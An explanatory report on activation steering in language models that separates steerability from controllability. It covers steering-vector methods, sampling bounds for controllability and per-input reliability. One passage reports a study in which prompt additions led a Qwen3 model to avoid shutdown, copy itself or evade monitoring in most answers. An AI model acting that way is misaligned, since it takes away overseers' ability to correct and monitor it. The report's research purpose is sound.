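# Does changing a model's internals give control over its outputs? How to tell steerability from controllability

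## What it means to change a model's internals, and the two claims this can support

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time. It assigns a probability to every piece that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers usually change what a model writes by training it further or rewording the prompt. Researchers can also alter the numbers the network computes while it runs, without changing the prompt. An intervention here means any change to those numbers, or to the network's stored weights, made to alter the outputs.

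Changing a model's internals often shifts its outputs in the direction the researcher wanted, but this alone doesn't show control. An edit that works on average can still do nothing on some prompts, have the opposite effect on others, or garble the text when its strength is increased. Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights, because outsiders cannot edit the internals of a model that runs on someone else's servers.

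### Layers, activations and the next token

The network first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that is used throughout this literature, has 32 of them. Each layer updates every token's list, mixing in information from earlier tokens, and passes the lists on. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. An activation holds 4,096 numbers in the model that *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies most closely.

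After the last layer, a matrix converts the last token's activation into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Write h for an activation. The commonest intervention replaces it:

h → h + αv

Here v, the steering vector, is a fixed list of numbers the same length as h, and α is the strength, which papers also call the coefficient or dose. The layers above then compute from the altered activation, and the weights do not change.

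*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses an approximation to explain why adding the same vector v to every activation pushes the text in a particular direction. If h is an activation and C is the step that turns activations into token scores, then C(h + v) ≈ C(h) + C(v), so v adds its own token scores to those the model already had. If C(v) gives the wanted token a high score, that token becomes more likely, but if C(v) favours unrelated tokens, the change is unpredictable. Some concepts are detectable in the activations but do not line up with the output scores, and steering with them has no effect. Across five models, the paper's measure of how accessible a concept is to this final step correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest shift in probability that steering achieved.

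Even in a simple case, equal increases in the strength α can change a model's behaviour by very different amounts. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 1 and 2, so softmax gives them probabilities of 27% and 73%. If each unit of α adds 2 to the first token's score, the first unit raises that token's probability from 27% to 73%, the second raises it to 95%, and the third to 99%.

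### Making a steering vector from contrasting examples

The standard method is contrastive activation addition, which She and colleagues credit to a 2024 paper by Panickssery and colleagues on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal and corrigibility (accepting correction).

1. Write pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour of interest. A typical pair is one two-option question, followed in one copy by the answer letter that shows the behaviour and in the other by the letter that does not.
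2. Run the model on both texts and record the activation at a chosen layer, at the token where the texts differ. Call these h⁺ and h⁻.
3. Subtract, to get h⁺ − h⁻ for every pair.
4. Average the differences over all n pairs: v = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻).
5. While the model writes its answer to a new prompt, add αv at the same layer. A negative α pushes the other way.

Averaging tends to cancel out the subject of any one question and keeps whatever consistently separates the two sides, including accidents of the data. For example, if the sycophantic answer were always option A, v would also push towards the letter A.

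Other methods keep the contrast but differ in the other steps. She and colleagues normalised 256 differences, took the direction along which they varied most (the first principal component) and added it to the top ten layers at a strength of 40. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) starts from 400 plain statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", and puts an instruction before half of them, for instance to speak as someone afraid of marriage. It gives −1 to 1 as the usual range of strengths. Strengths of 40 and 0.5 cannot be compared across papers, since each number is meaningful only for its own vector and layers.

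Their paper also shows how much the results depend on step 2. Every prompt ended with the same few formatting tokens, and the researchers varied only which of these they read the activation from. When they used the marker that opens the line naming the speaker, they could steer Llama-3.1-8B towards 74.5% of the fears they tried, compared with 10.3% when they used the marker that closes that line. For moods, the closing marker worked better, at 99% compared with 72.5% for the opening one. A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot be steered.

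Steering vectors are the main case in what follows, but researchers have other ways in:

- A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few "features" that often match a recognisable concept, and the researcher fixes one feature at a chosen value, as *The Eiffel Tower Llama* did to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct obsessed with the tower.
- Single-neuron interventions raise, lower or zero one number in the network's computation.
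- Activation replacement, or patching, records an activation from one run of the model and puts it in place of the corresponding activation in another.
- Weight edits change the stored numbers themselves, so the change applies to every later run until someone undoes it; *From Weights to Activations* (2026) treats steering and changes of this kind as two ways of adapting a model.

### How far steering reaches: the study of 512 concepts

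*Science* published one of the broadest demonstrations of steerability on 19 February 2026, a year after it appeared as a preprint, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025). The team looked for 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, kinds of expert, personas, and fondness for a particular place. To extract a concept such as "conspiracy theorist", they compared the model's activations on 100 related prompts with those on 100 unrelated ones, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. They used a recursive feature machine, an algorithm that learns which directions in its input best predict a label, instead of averaging the differences. This took less than a minute on one graphics processor, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output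 Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026).

Adding a vector to a model's internals can visibly change its output. Asked whether Newton was born in America, unedited Llama-3.1-8B answers that Isaac Newton was born in Lincolnshire. With a vector for the American football player Cam Newton added, it answers that Cameron Newton was born in Atlanta. With another vector added, a request to restate a Python program produced a JavaScript translation. The researchers ran 15 of the translations that an automated judge had given full marks, and 14 passed at least five test cases without changes.

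One experiment in the preprint shows more than a shift in one direction. The team learned a sentiment vector from product reviews with star ratings, then had the model review an "average" version of each of 100 items with the vector applied at different strengths. The mean rating moved between the bottom and the top of the scale, and intermediate strengths gave mildly good and mildly bad reviews. But the mean over 100 items could change smoothly even if the ratings of individual items jumped around.

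The *Science* study found that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable", as quoted by UC San Diego. The comparison rests on three Llama models, and the team could not test closed commercial models such as Claude. Davarmanesh and colleagues, who share an author with that study, retested the same 512 concepts on Llama-3.1-8B. The earlier method steered 49.3% of them. Choosing the token by a rule instead of fixing it in advance raised this to 78.2%, and their full method reached about 95%. So much of what made the small model seem hard to steer came from how the researchers had extracted the vectors. Larger models may well be more steerable, but the gap between models depends on the method, and a better method leaves an 8-billion-parameter model with little room to improve.

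The trend also doesn't hold for every method. *Do No Harm Navigating and Nudging AI Moral Choices* adjusted sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as fairness and empathy, and found Llama 3.3 more resistant to steering than the older Llama 3.1, especially on moral questions. Steerability can also lag behind ability within a single model. She et al. tried to steer copies of one model saved at successive points in its training. Vectors for anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, although the model could already write angrily when prompted to.

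### A push and a controlled movement

A loaded shopping trolley with one bad wheel moves forward when you push it, but it is hard to stop on a chalk line. The same push sends it further when it is half empty, and it veers by an amount that depends on the floor. A hard enough push tips it over, and pulling it back does not return it along the path it took. Being able to move the trolley is therefore not a good enough reason to let it roll towards a parked car.

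Steerability is the degree to which an intervention moves a model's outputs in the chosen direction. Controllability is the ability to bring the outputs to a stated target from all relevant starting inputs, with an effect that is predictable, bounded and reversible. (Formal control theory defines controllability more narrowly, which is relevant when the claim must be stated exactly.) The *Science* study provides strong evidence of steerability but little evidence of controllability beyond the review experiment, which is suggestive.

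Published work does not keep steerability and controllability separate. She et al. treat the words as synonyms, using "controllability" in their title but measuring what they call linear steerability, the ability to adjust outputs by linear changes to the activations. They also concede in their introduction that researchers cannot reliably predict what such interventions will do, which is enough to rule out the word "controllability" under the stricter definition.

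Others treat any large, reliable shift in behaviour as evidence about control. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) defines steerability as how reliably one can shift behaviour towards intended outcomes. It tests this with short additions to the prompt, without editing the model's internals, on 76 scenarios that tempt a model to avoid shutdown, copy itself or evade monitoring. One version of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, produced such behaviour in 81.69% of valid answers after an addition that encouraged it and in 2.82% after one that forbade it. The paper concludes that greater capability does not imply weaker control in this setting, and it limits its claims to the test protocol. However, the test measures the difference in behaviour under two opposing prompts. The paper also notes that attackers can exploit the same responsiveness,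 which is a good reason not to treat a high steerability score as a safety result in itself.

Some authors instead require much more of a model before calling it steerable. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) define a steerable model as one that reliably satisfies a wide range of specific user goals. They asked models to rewrite texts to a stated reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary range and length, and measured how far each result was from the request. They divided this error into miscalibration (too much or too little of the requested change) and side effects (changes nobody asked for). The largest model in their main comparison, with 70 billion parameters, had a median error of 0.452, against 0.770 for choosing levels at random. They conclude that current models are not steerable, and that neither newer nor larger models do meaningfully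 better.

This finding is compatible with the *Science* result because the two studies tested different things. The *Science* study edited activations and checked whether a concept appeared in the answer. Chang and colleagues used prompts and checked whether the text matched what the user had asked for, which is close to a test of controllability. That test is harder, and a model can fail it while doing well on the first.

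Definitions of steerability vary, even among specialists in steering vectors. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) calls a model steerable if people can easily make it adopt various behaviours. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) counts both the size of the effect and its reliability across inputs, and notes that this is broader than the definition in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024). From here on, steerability means only movement in the chosen direction, and reliability counts towards controllability. Where a paper uses either word differently, this report states what the paper measured.

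### Who needs which claim

Steerability may be all that matters to a researcher who wants to know how a model represents a concept. If adding a vector makes the model talk like someone afraid of marriage, the vector is related to that fear, even if the effect is inconsistent.

A company that adds a vector to make an advice service less sycophantic needs more than a large average drop in flattery in its tests, because the vector may still do nothing for a particular customer's question or make the flattery worse. Increasing the vector's strength won't necessarily help. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) found that expression of a trait rises with strength and then falls, often with damage to the text. Some of the average drop may also come from answers that avoid the question, and a single average would not reveal any of these problems.

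The literature disagrees about how serious this problem is. *From Weights to Activations* claims that steering works robustly across diverse concepts, models and tasks. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, report that success depends heavily on the prompt, the concept, the model and the configuration, and Braun and colleagues note that steering can even be counterproductive. These claims are compatible if the first is about steerability, since a method may work somewhere for nearly every concept and still fail on many of the inputs that a particular user cares about. The company needs evidence about how steering performs on those inputs, at the steering strength it plans to use.

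## Stating a claim of control so that it can be tested

Suppose a company wants its advice service to write formally to some customers and casually to others, and its engineers report that they can control the model's formality with a steering vector. Nobody can test that report as it stands. The engineers haven't said which levels of formality they can produce, on which questions, or how far off an answer may be before it counts as a miss. A version that a test could refute would be longer:

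*At every formality level from 0 to 1, for at least 90% of the questions our customers send, some strength between −2 and 2 of this vector at layer 15 brings the answer within 0.1 of that level on this scorer, and changes the answer's length by no more than a fifth.*

The numbers are invented. The sentence specifies six things: the behaviour and how to score it, the target values, the population of inputs, the permitted interventions, the tolerance, and the limit on side effects. Changing any of them can turn a success into a failure, even if the model stays the same.

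### The six choices

The claim has to name a narrow behaviour, because success in controlling one behaviour is poor evidence of success with another. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering vectors with prompts across five classes of behaviour. With Llama 3.1 8B, steering scored 90.8 on personality traits and prompting scored 87.9. On public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. The claim "We can control the model's persona" is too broad because it would cover both results.

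The scorer matters as much as the name of the behaviour. Chang and colleagues used fixed rules, such as a word count or a formula for reading difficulty, because a rule gives the same score every time and anyone can audit it. With a trained scorer, an apparent steering error may be the scorer's mistake. Their formality score depends on the mix of parts of speech in the text, while the formality experiment described below used a neural network, so "formality" refers to a different measurement in each.

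Choosing easy targets can double a score. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, took passages from Wikipedia and searched for up to ten extra tokens that would make the model output a chosen token next. With Falcon-7b, a small open-weight model, the search succeeded 97% of the time when the target was the passage's actual next token, about 89% for the 75 tokens the model already thought likeliest, and 46% for targets drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking of tokens by likelihood. These figures are lower limits, since a better search might find more. Everyday requests are similarly skewed. People often ask for a text that is more formal and longer, but seldom for one that is more formal and shorter, so Chang and colleagues sampled their targets evenly to give both the same weight.

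The company should draw its test inputs from the questions its customers send, including the awkward ones. If it tests only polite, well-formed questions, the results support a claim of control only for questions of that kind.

The claim should describe the permitted interventions in the most detail, giving the vector, the layer, the tokens it applies to and the range of strengths. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) treats an intervention's effect as evidence only for the declared model, layer, set of features, type of edit and target metric, and warns that it does not certify the model as safe in general. The claim must also distinguish prompts from internal edits. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove under practical assumptions that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation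 that any prompt could produce, because prompts are strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary and can produce only a countable set of activations. Even a vector built to match some prompt's activation at one token diverges from it at the next. The proof concerns exact internal states, so a prompt may still lead to the same text as a steering vector, but success with one method does not guarantee success with the other.

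A model writes text from discrete tokens, so there may be no answer that scores exactly 0.3 when that is the target, and a tester has to accept scores within some tolerance of it. A wider tolerance makes the claim of control weaker. With a tolerance of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a model that always scored 0.5 would hit every target.

Finally, the claim needs a limit on what else may change. Chang and colleagues treat each text as a point in a space with one axis per attribute, and the user's request as an arrow from the original text to the desired one. They calculate how much of the actual movement was at right angles to that arrow, on a scale from 0, where the text changed only along the requested direction, to 1, where none of the movement was along it. The median for Llama-3.3-70B, the best model in their main comparison, was 0.718. They tested prompts, but the calculation works for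 any method. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) evaluates internal interventions on six properties, including how well they preserve other behaviour.

### Reachable from one start, controllable from all

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control, already has precise terms for much of this. Bhargava and colleagues adapted them to prompts and exact output tokens. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) apply them to any measurable property of a model's output, with statistical guarantees. Apple released their toolkit, *GenCtrl*, with a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

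They describe a conversation as a control process. It begins from a starting input x₀. At each turn the operator makes a move u from a set U of permitted moves, and the model replies. A move can be a prompt, a steering vector or anything else the operator is able to adjust. A scoring function turns the reply at turn t into a measured value yₜ, such as a length or a formality score. The reachable set is then

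R(x₀, U, t) = { y : some moves u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ from U give yₜ = y }

If an operator starts from "Hi" and can get the model to write strings of two, three and five characters but never four, the reachable set is {2, 3, 5}. For a continuous score, Cheng and colleagues add a tolerance γ and count a value as reachable if some sequence of moves brings the score within γ of it.

Each reachable set is defined for one starting input. The system is *controllable* on a set of target values if, after some fixed number of turns, every target is reachable from every starting input. This standard is strict, because the system fails it if even one target is unreachable from one starting input. The paper therefore uses the *α-controllable set*, which contains the values that are reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of starting inputs.

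Cheng and colleagues illustrate it with four starts: an empty prompt, "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey". The operator asks for sentences of 1 to 10 words, and the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from exactly three of the four starts. With α = 0.25, the α-controllable set is {2, 3, 5, 8}. The three starts can differ from one length to the next. If length 2 fails from the empty prompt, 3 from "Hi", 5 from "Hello" and 8 from "Hey", all four lengths belong to the set even though no start reaches all four. Similarly, the engineers' claim above is that 90% of questions work at each level of formality, which is weaker than claiming that the same 90% of questions work at every level.

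### Knowing that a move exists, and knowing which one to make

Under all of these definitions, a value is reachable if some setting produces it, even if that setting differs between questions. Suppose a strength of 1 produces a formality of 0.3 on question A and 0.7 on question B, and a strength of 2 does the reverse. Both values are reachable from both questions, so the system is fully controllable on {0.3, 0.7}. But an operator who wants 0.3 and sets the strength to 1 will get 0.3 on question A and 0.7 on question B. To find the right strength, the operator has to run the model and score the answers for each question.

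In engineering, a controller chooses the right move. Cheng and colleagues leave its design to future work and study only what is possible, which they consider more basic. But they do separately measure *calibration*, the agreement between what the operator requests and what comes out. For each starting input, they calculate a rank correlation to test whether asking for more gives more, a linear correlation to test whether the relationship is close to a straight line, and the mean absolute error to measure how far the result is from the request on average. Both correlations can be applied directly to steering vectors, but the error can't, because a strength of 1.5 is not a request for any particular level of formality until someone has worked out which level it should produce.

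A system can be controllable but badly calibrated. Cheng and colleagues asked image generators for pictures with a given percentage of colour saturation. Two of the models, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced pictures across the whole range, but the correlation between requested and obtained saturation was below 0.1, so the request was almost useless for choosing a level.

Conversely, SmolLM3-3B, a small model from Hugging Face, was highly accurate on average when asked for an even or an odd number, but neither outcome was in the estimated controllable set. A value has to be reachable from every start in the sample to be included, so a few bad starts can exclude it even if the model reaches it reliably from all the others.

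The formal definition is therefore narrower than this report's, which also takes in calibration, limits on the effect and the ability to reverse it.

### How many runs the test needs

A tester can't try every customer question with every strength, so they have to sample. *GenCtrl* gives two theorems on how much sampling is enough, and neither requires knowing how the model works inside.

The theorem on reachability concerns a single starting input. Divide the range of the score into N bins, and ignore any bin that a randomly chosen move hits with a probability below p. A bin that remains escapes one run with a probability of at most 1 − p, and escapes m independent runs with a probability of at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance that at least one of the N bins goes unseen is therefore at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ_R, the tester needs

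m ≥ max( N, log(δ_R / N) / log(1 − p) )

The theorem on controllability concerns the number of starting inputs. The estimate of the controllable set is the intersection of the sampled reachable sets, which means that a value stays in only if it turned up from every start. A value that fewer than 1 − α of all starts can reach should not be there, and it survives k random starts with a probability of at most (1 − α)ᵏ. This leads to

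k ≥ log(ε δ_C) / log(1 − α)

ε limits the total weight of the values that the estimate wrongly includes, and δ_C is the allowed chance of drawing an unrepresentative set of starts. The whole result holds with probability at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ, because all k reachable sets must be right.

Suppose the test of the formality claim uses 10 bins, p = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.0005. Then log(0.00005) / log(0.95) is 193.1, so each question needs m = 194 runs. With α = 0.1 and ε = δ_C = 0.05, log(0.0025) / log(0.9) is 56.9, so the test needs k = 57 questions. That makes 57 × 194 = 11,058 runs in total, and the joint confidence is 0.95 × 0.9995⁵⁷, or about 0.92.

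The value of δ_R looks needlessly strict, and a tester might prefer the customary 0.05. That would cut m to 104 and the total to 5,928 runs. It would also cut the joint confidence to 0.95 × 0.95⁵⁷, which is about 0.05. A 5% risk on each question is harmless for one question, but over 57 of them it leaves almost no guarantee. The toolkit avoids this trap by asking for the joint confidence and searching for the values of δ_R and δ_C that achieve it with the fewest runs. (In the paper δ is the allowed chance of failure, so "confidence δ = 0.05" on its plots means 95%.)

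The bound can require more runs than necessary. Cheng and colleagues tested the reachability theorem on one starting input with Gemma3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google, using 10,000 of the model's replies to approximate the ground truth. The formula gave a requirement of 104 runs, but in 200 repetitions of the test, about 40 runs were enough to reach the guaranteed confidence.

A value that never turns up in the test may still be reachable by a rare move, since p = 0.05 only covers values that at least 5% of random moves produce. That threshold is reasonable for formality. For a dangerous output that one move in a thousand might trigger, p has to be lowered to 0.001, and the example then needs 9,899 runs per question and over 560,000 in total.

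When α is above zero, the estimated controllable set can also omit values that belong in it, although Cheng and colleagues describe it as free of such omissions. For example, if 99% of questions can reach a certain formality, that value qualifies for the α = 0.1 set. But the estimate includes it only if all 57 randomly chosen questions can reach it, which happens just 56% of the time. So the test is better at catching false claims of control than at proving that control is absent.

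No amount of sampling can justify the word "all", because if α is zero, the formula for k divides by zero and the number of questions becomes infinite.

### The formality experiment

Cheng and colleagues tried this on three small models, SmolLM3-3B, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B. The operator asked for a story with a randomly drawn formality between 0% and 100%, and a neural scorer rated the result. If the story missed the requested level, the operator reported the requested and obtained levels, said whether the story was too formal or too informal, and asked for another attempt. This continued for up to five turns. The researchers started from 61 conversation openings written by another model and did 204 runs from each, or 12,444 runs. The tolerance was 0.1, α was 0.1 and the joint confidence was 95%.

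These experiments controlled the models by prompting. The framework allows internal interventions as moves, but nobody edited an activation here.

When the request included no examples, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns, and all tended towards formal text. When the first message also included five sample stories, at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% formality, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach the whole range by the fifth turn, while SmolLM3-3B could reach 57% of it. For Qwen and Gemma, one turn with five examples achieved more than five turns of correction without examples, but for SmolLM it achieved less.

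The models' ranking changed with the task. The table gives coverage, the share of possible values that fell in the estimated controllable set, with five examples and after five turns.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, 0 to 1 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| String length, 1 to 10 characters | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
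| Even or odd number | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Gemma was the best or joint best on the first three tasks but could not reliably produce both even and odd numbers, which is the easiest of the four tasks for a person. These runs always used the most likely next token. When the researchers instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, as chat services often do, all three models scored 1.00 on even and odd numbers. Cheng and colleagues found the same broad trends either way, but a change from 0.00 to 1.00 is large enough that a claim of control should state the sampling settings.

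In its transcripts, Qwen3-4B tended to take the sample story closest to the requested level and change a few words, which suggests how it covered the whole range. When asked for 76.19%, it wrote a sentence about boarding a train that scored 64.04%, then reworded it and scored 76.31%. The examples were therefore an important part of the intervention, and a claim of control that left them out would be false.

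Feedback did not make the models settle on the target. Many runs overshot it, especially those by Qwen and Gemma with five examples, even though each correction gave the target and the score. In one transcript, the operator asked for 96.31% and Qwen's first reply scored 99.72%. Qwen then told someone to proceed to "the designated location" in three slightly different ways, never scored below 99.62%, and finished by repeating a sentence it had already tried. With a tolerance of 0.1 (10 percentage points), all these replies count as hits, so the test would record success at this target even though the model had stopped responding to correction.

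Across five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, tested without examples, coverage kept rising with size, but calibration improved little beyond the middle of the range. (The paper's text gives five turns for this comparison, but a caption gives one.) The 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Cheng and colleagues compare this with one third, the average error of a model that picks its formality at random. A model that ignored the request and always wrote at a formality of 0.5 would have a lower average error, exactly 0.25. The 14B model did respond to requests, since its scores rose with the level requested, but its average error was no better than that of a model that always wrote at 0.5. Qwen3-4B with five examples had a median error of 0.09, so a good prompt improved accuracy more than ten billion extra parameters did.

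### Where the guarantee stops

As Cheng and colleagues stress, the guarantees hold only for the chosen moves, scorer and starting inputs. They also depend on how often the tester tries each move, because p is a probability over randomly drawn moves. For the formality experiment, Cheng and colleagues chose starting inputs unrelated to formality, because earlier work had found that models needed longer conversations to succeed when the prompt conflicted with the task. A company whose customers write in heavy slang or legal prose therefore can't assume that the 1.00 for Qwen3-4B applies to those customers.

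It applies even less to steering vectors. To test the engineers' claim with the same method, the company would draw customer questions at random, draw a strength between −2 and 2 for each run, and score the answers. The number of runs would not change, because the formulas don't depend on the kind of move. Coverage might be higher or lower than with prompting, and the published experiments give no basis for guessing which. They were also run only on small models. The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile* notes that the study left out frontier models such as GPT-5, which many people use every day.

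Including side effects in the guarantee can require many more test runs. Controlling four attributes together, with ten bins for each, gives up to 10,000 combinations to cover, and the theorem requires at least as many runs as bins. Real attributes tend to be correlated, which reduces the number of combinations, but Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales badly to complicated targets at high precision. They recommend coarser bins, in the extreme case just "safe" and "unsafe". For the formality claim, the company could keep its ten levels and split each into answers that stay within the length limit and answers that exceed it. That makes 20 bins and raises m from 194 to 207.

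When a test fails, the method shows which values were out of reach and which attempts missed them, but not why, because it treats the model as a black box. To fix the failure, an engineer has to examine the model's internals or correct its activations as it generates text, as *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) proposes.

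## Measuring how reliably the effect follows the intervention

Sampling can show that some strength of a steering vector reaches a target. But an operator usually applies one strength to every input, so a tester also has to measure the effect of that strength on each input. Papers often report only the average shift, which is weak evidence of reliability.

A reader needs to see how much the score for the target behaviour shifts on each input, or at least how many shifts are negative, because the mean and standard deviation don't show how often an intervention backfires. Suppose engineers try a vector on 100 inputs, and the score rises by 2 on 70 of them and falls by 1 on the other 30. The mean shift is (70 × 2 − 30 × 1) / 100 = +1.1, even though the vector pushed 30% of the inputs the wrong way. If the score instead rose by 0.5 on 84 inputs and by 4.25 on the other 16, the mean would still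 be +1.1 and the standard deviation would still be about 1.37, but no input would move the wrong way.

### The shift on one input, the share that go wrong, and the curve

The cleanest measurements come from questions with two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour (y⁺) and one that does not (y⁻). A researcher can take the model's scores for the two answers, before softmax, and subtract one from the other:

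m(x) = score(y⁺) − score(y⁻)

If m is positive, the model favours the answer that shows the behaviour. Tan and colleagues call this the model's propensity. They prefer it to the probability because it avoids the uneven effect of softmax. The shift on input x is

Δm(x) = m(x) with steering − m(x) without steering

An input is anti-steerable if Δm(x) is negative, and the anti-steerable share is the fraction of test inputs for which this happens.

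A shift in the score m does not always change the model's answer. If m goes from −6 to −4, the probability of the target answer rises only from 0.2% to 1.8%. A shift of the same size, from −1 to +1, makes the model switch answers. A tester should therefore also count how many answers change.

The remaining measure is the curve of effect against strength. Tan and colleagues calculated m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line and used its slope as their steerability score. They call an input anti-steerable if its slope is negative. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares m with and without the vector, mostly at a strength of 1. The two definitions can give different results for the same input. For example, if m is −4 at a strength of −1, 0 without steering, and −1 at a strength of 1, the fitted slope is +1.5, so the input counts as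 steerable, but applying the vector at a strength of 1 lowers m. A company that plans to use the vector at a strength of 1 needs to know the shift in m at that strength. It also needs the curve to know how far it can change the strength before the effect reverses.

### How Tan and colleagues found the problem

Tan and colleagues describe their 2024 study as the first to analyse how steering varies from one example to the next. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets, most of which contained 1,000 questions written by a language model to test for one trait or attitude. They built a vector from 40% of each dataset, used 10% to choose settings such as the layer, and tested on the remaining half.

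For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely between inputs, and some were negative. In several datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning their slopes were negative. Where the median slope was low, the slopes often formed two clusters, one on each side of the median, so few inputs had a slope near it.

Part of the cause was the letter assigned to the target answer. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether A or B stood for the target behaviour, which should have kept the vector from encoding a bias towards one letter. But the models were still easier to steer when the target answer had a particular letter, which was B in a dataset about accepting correction and A in one about a model's awareness of itself. The letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation for some datasets and very little for others. Since balancing the data did not remove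 the bias, a tester has to report results separately for each answer format to see it.

Datasets that steered well on Llama also tended to steer well on Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.769. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, though they compared only two models. If a behaviour steers badly on one model, that is at least some evidence that it will steer badly on another.

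### Why some behaviours steer more reliably

*Understanding (Un)Reliability* investigated why datasets differ so much. It tested 36 datasets on Llama-2-7B chat, with 250 training examples and 500 test questions for each. The intervention shifted the model's output the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Its results count against explaining unreliable steering by noisy vectors from too few examples or by badly worded training prompts. Vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied a lot, but with 200 to 500 examples, a new sample gave almost the same vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means the same direction). More examples of the same kind would therefore change very little. The researchers also tried seven prompt formats, with and without instructions, worked examples and a ready-made answer. The resulting vectors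 pointed in quite different directions, with similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no format was clearly better. A dataset that steered badly with one format tended to steer badly with the others.

Steering was more reliable on datasets where the steering vector closely matched the individual activation differences it averages. These datasets had larger shifts and fewer anti-steerable inputs. To see how the match can vary, suppose there are just two pairs of examples and two dimensions. If the differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. If they are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), and its similarity with each is only 0.32, so the average represents neither pair well.

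A related check measures how far each activation lies along the steering vector. The activations with and without the behaviour formed two tight, separate groups for behaviours that steered well, but overlapped for those that steered badly. Engineers can do both checks before steering anything, because the checks use only the activations recorded to build the vector.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same 36 datasets, attributes the unreliability to the method itself. Braun argues that a single straight direction often can't capture how the model represents a behaviour, and that adding the same vector everywhere is too crude. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation between geometry and steering in one model. Tan and colleagues suggested that some datasets may instead mix several behaviours that the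 model represents separately. If Braun is right, engineers need a more flexible intervention, but if the dataset is a mixture, they could split it and build a vector for each part.

### Forecasting from the concept

The accessibility measure in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* is meant to save engineers work by predicting whether steering will work for a concept before they try it. The measure correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the maximum effect of steering. To calculate it, a researcher takes the activation at a middle layer and applies the model's final scoring step to it, skipping the remaining layers. The measure is the share of prompts for which the correct next token ranks first, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of". It requires no training or steering. The paper's rule of thumb is that steering will have a negligible effect if the peak across all layers is below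 0.05, and will probably work if the peak is above 0.1.

The high correlations come from 24 matched sets of questions, each with two possible answers and about 22 items per answer. When the paper compared concepts with different formats and numbers of answers, the correlation fell to 0.18 and was not statistically significant. The concepts on a company's list are likely to vary in the same ways.

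Some of the correlation also comes from easy cases where a concept has no accessibility and steering has no effect. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation was only 0.50 to 0.52 on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, compared with 0.84 to 0.93 on Qwen-7B, Llama-8B and Qwen-1.5B. The paper describes this as a difference between smaller and larger models, but Qwen-1.5B is smaller than both Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B.

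Steering had little effect on two concepts that passed the 0.1 threshold. One set of questions about odd and even numbers had an accessibility of 0.27, and steering raised the probability of the target word by 0.003. A set about gender had an accessibility of 0.50, and the probability rose by 0.012. The paper attributes the small gain for gender to limited room for improvement, since the probability of "she" was already about 0.4, but that probability could still have risen a good deal. The measure can also select the wrong layer. For geography, it selected layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, where steering had 0.1% of the effect it had at layer 22.

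Engineers who test the vector after a false "yes" lose an afternoon. If they treat the forecast as evidence of control and skip the test, they may release a vector that does nothing. A false "no" could lead them to abandon a concept that another method can steer. According to the paper, some concepts with low accessibility should respond to sparse-autoencoder features.

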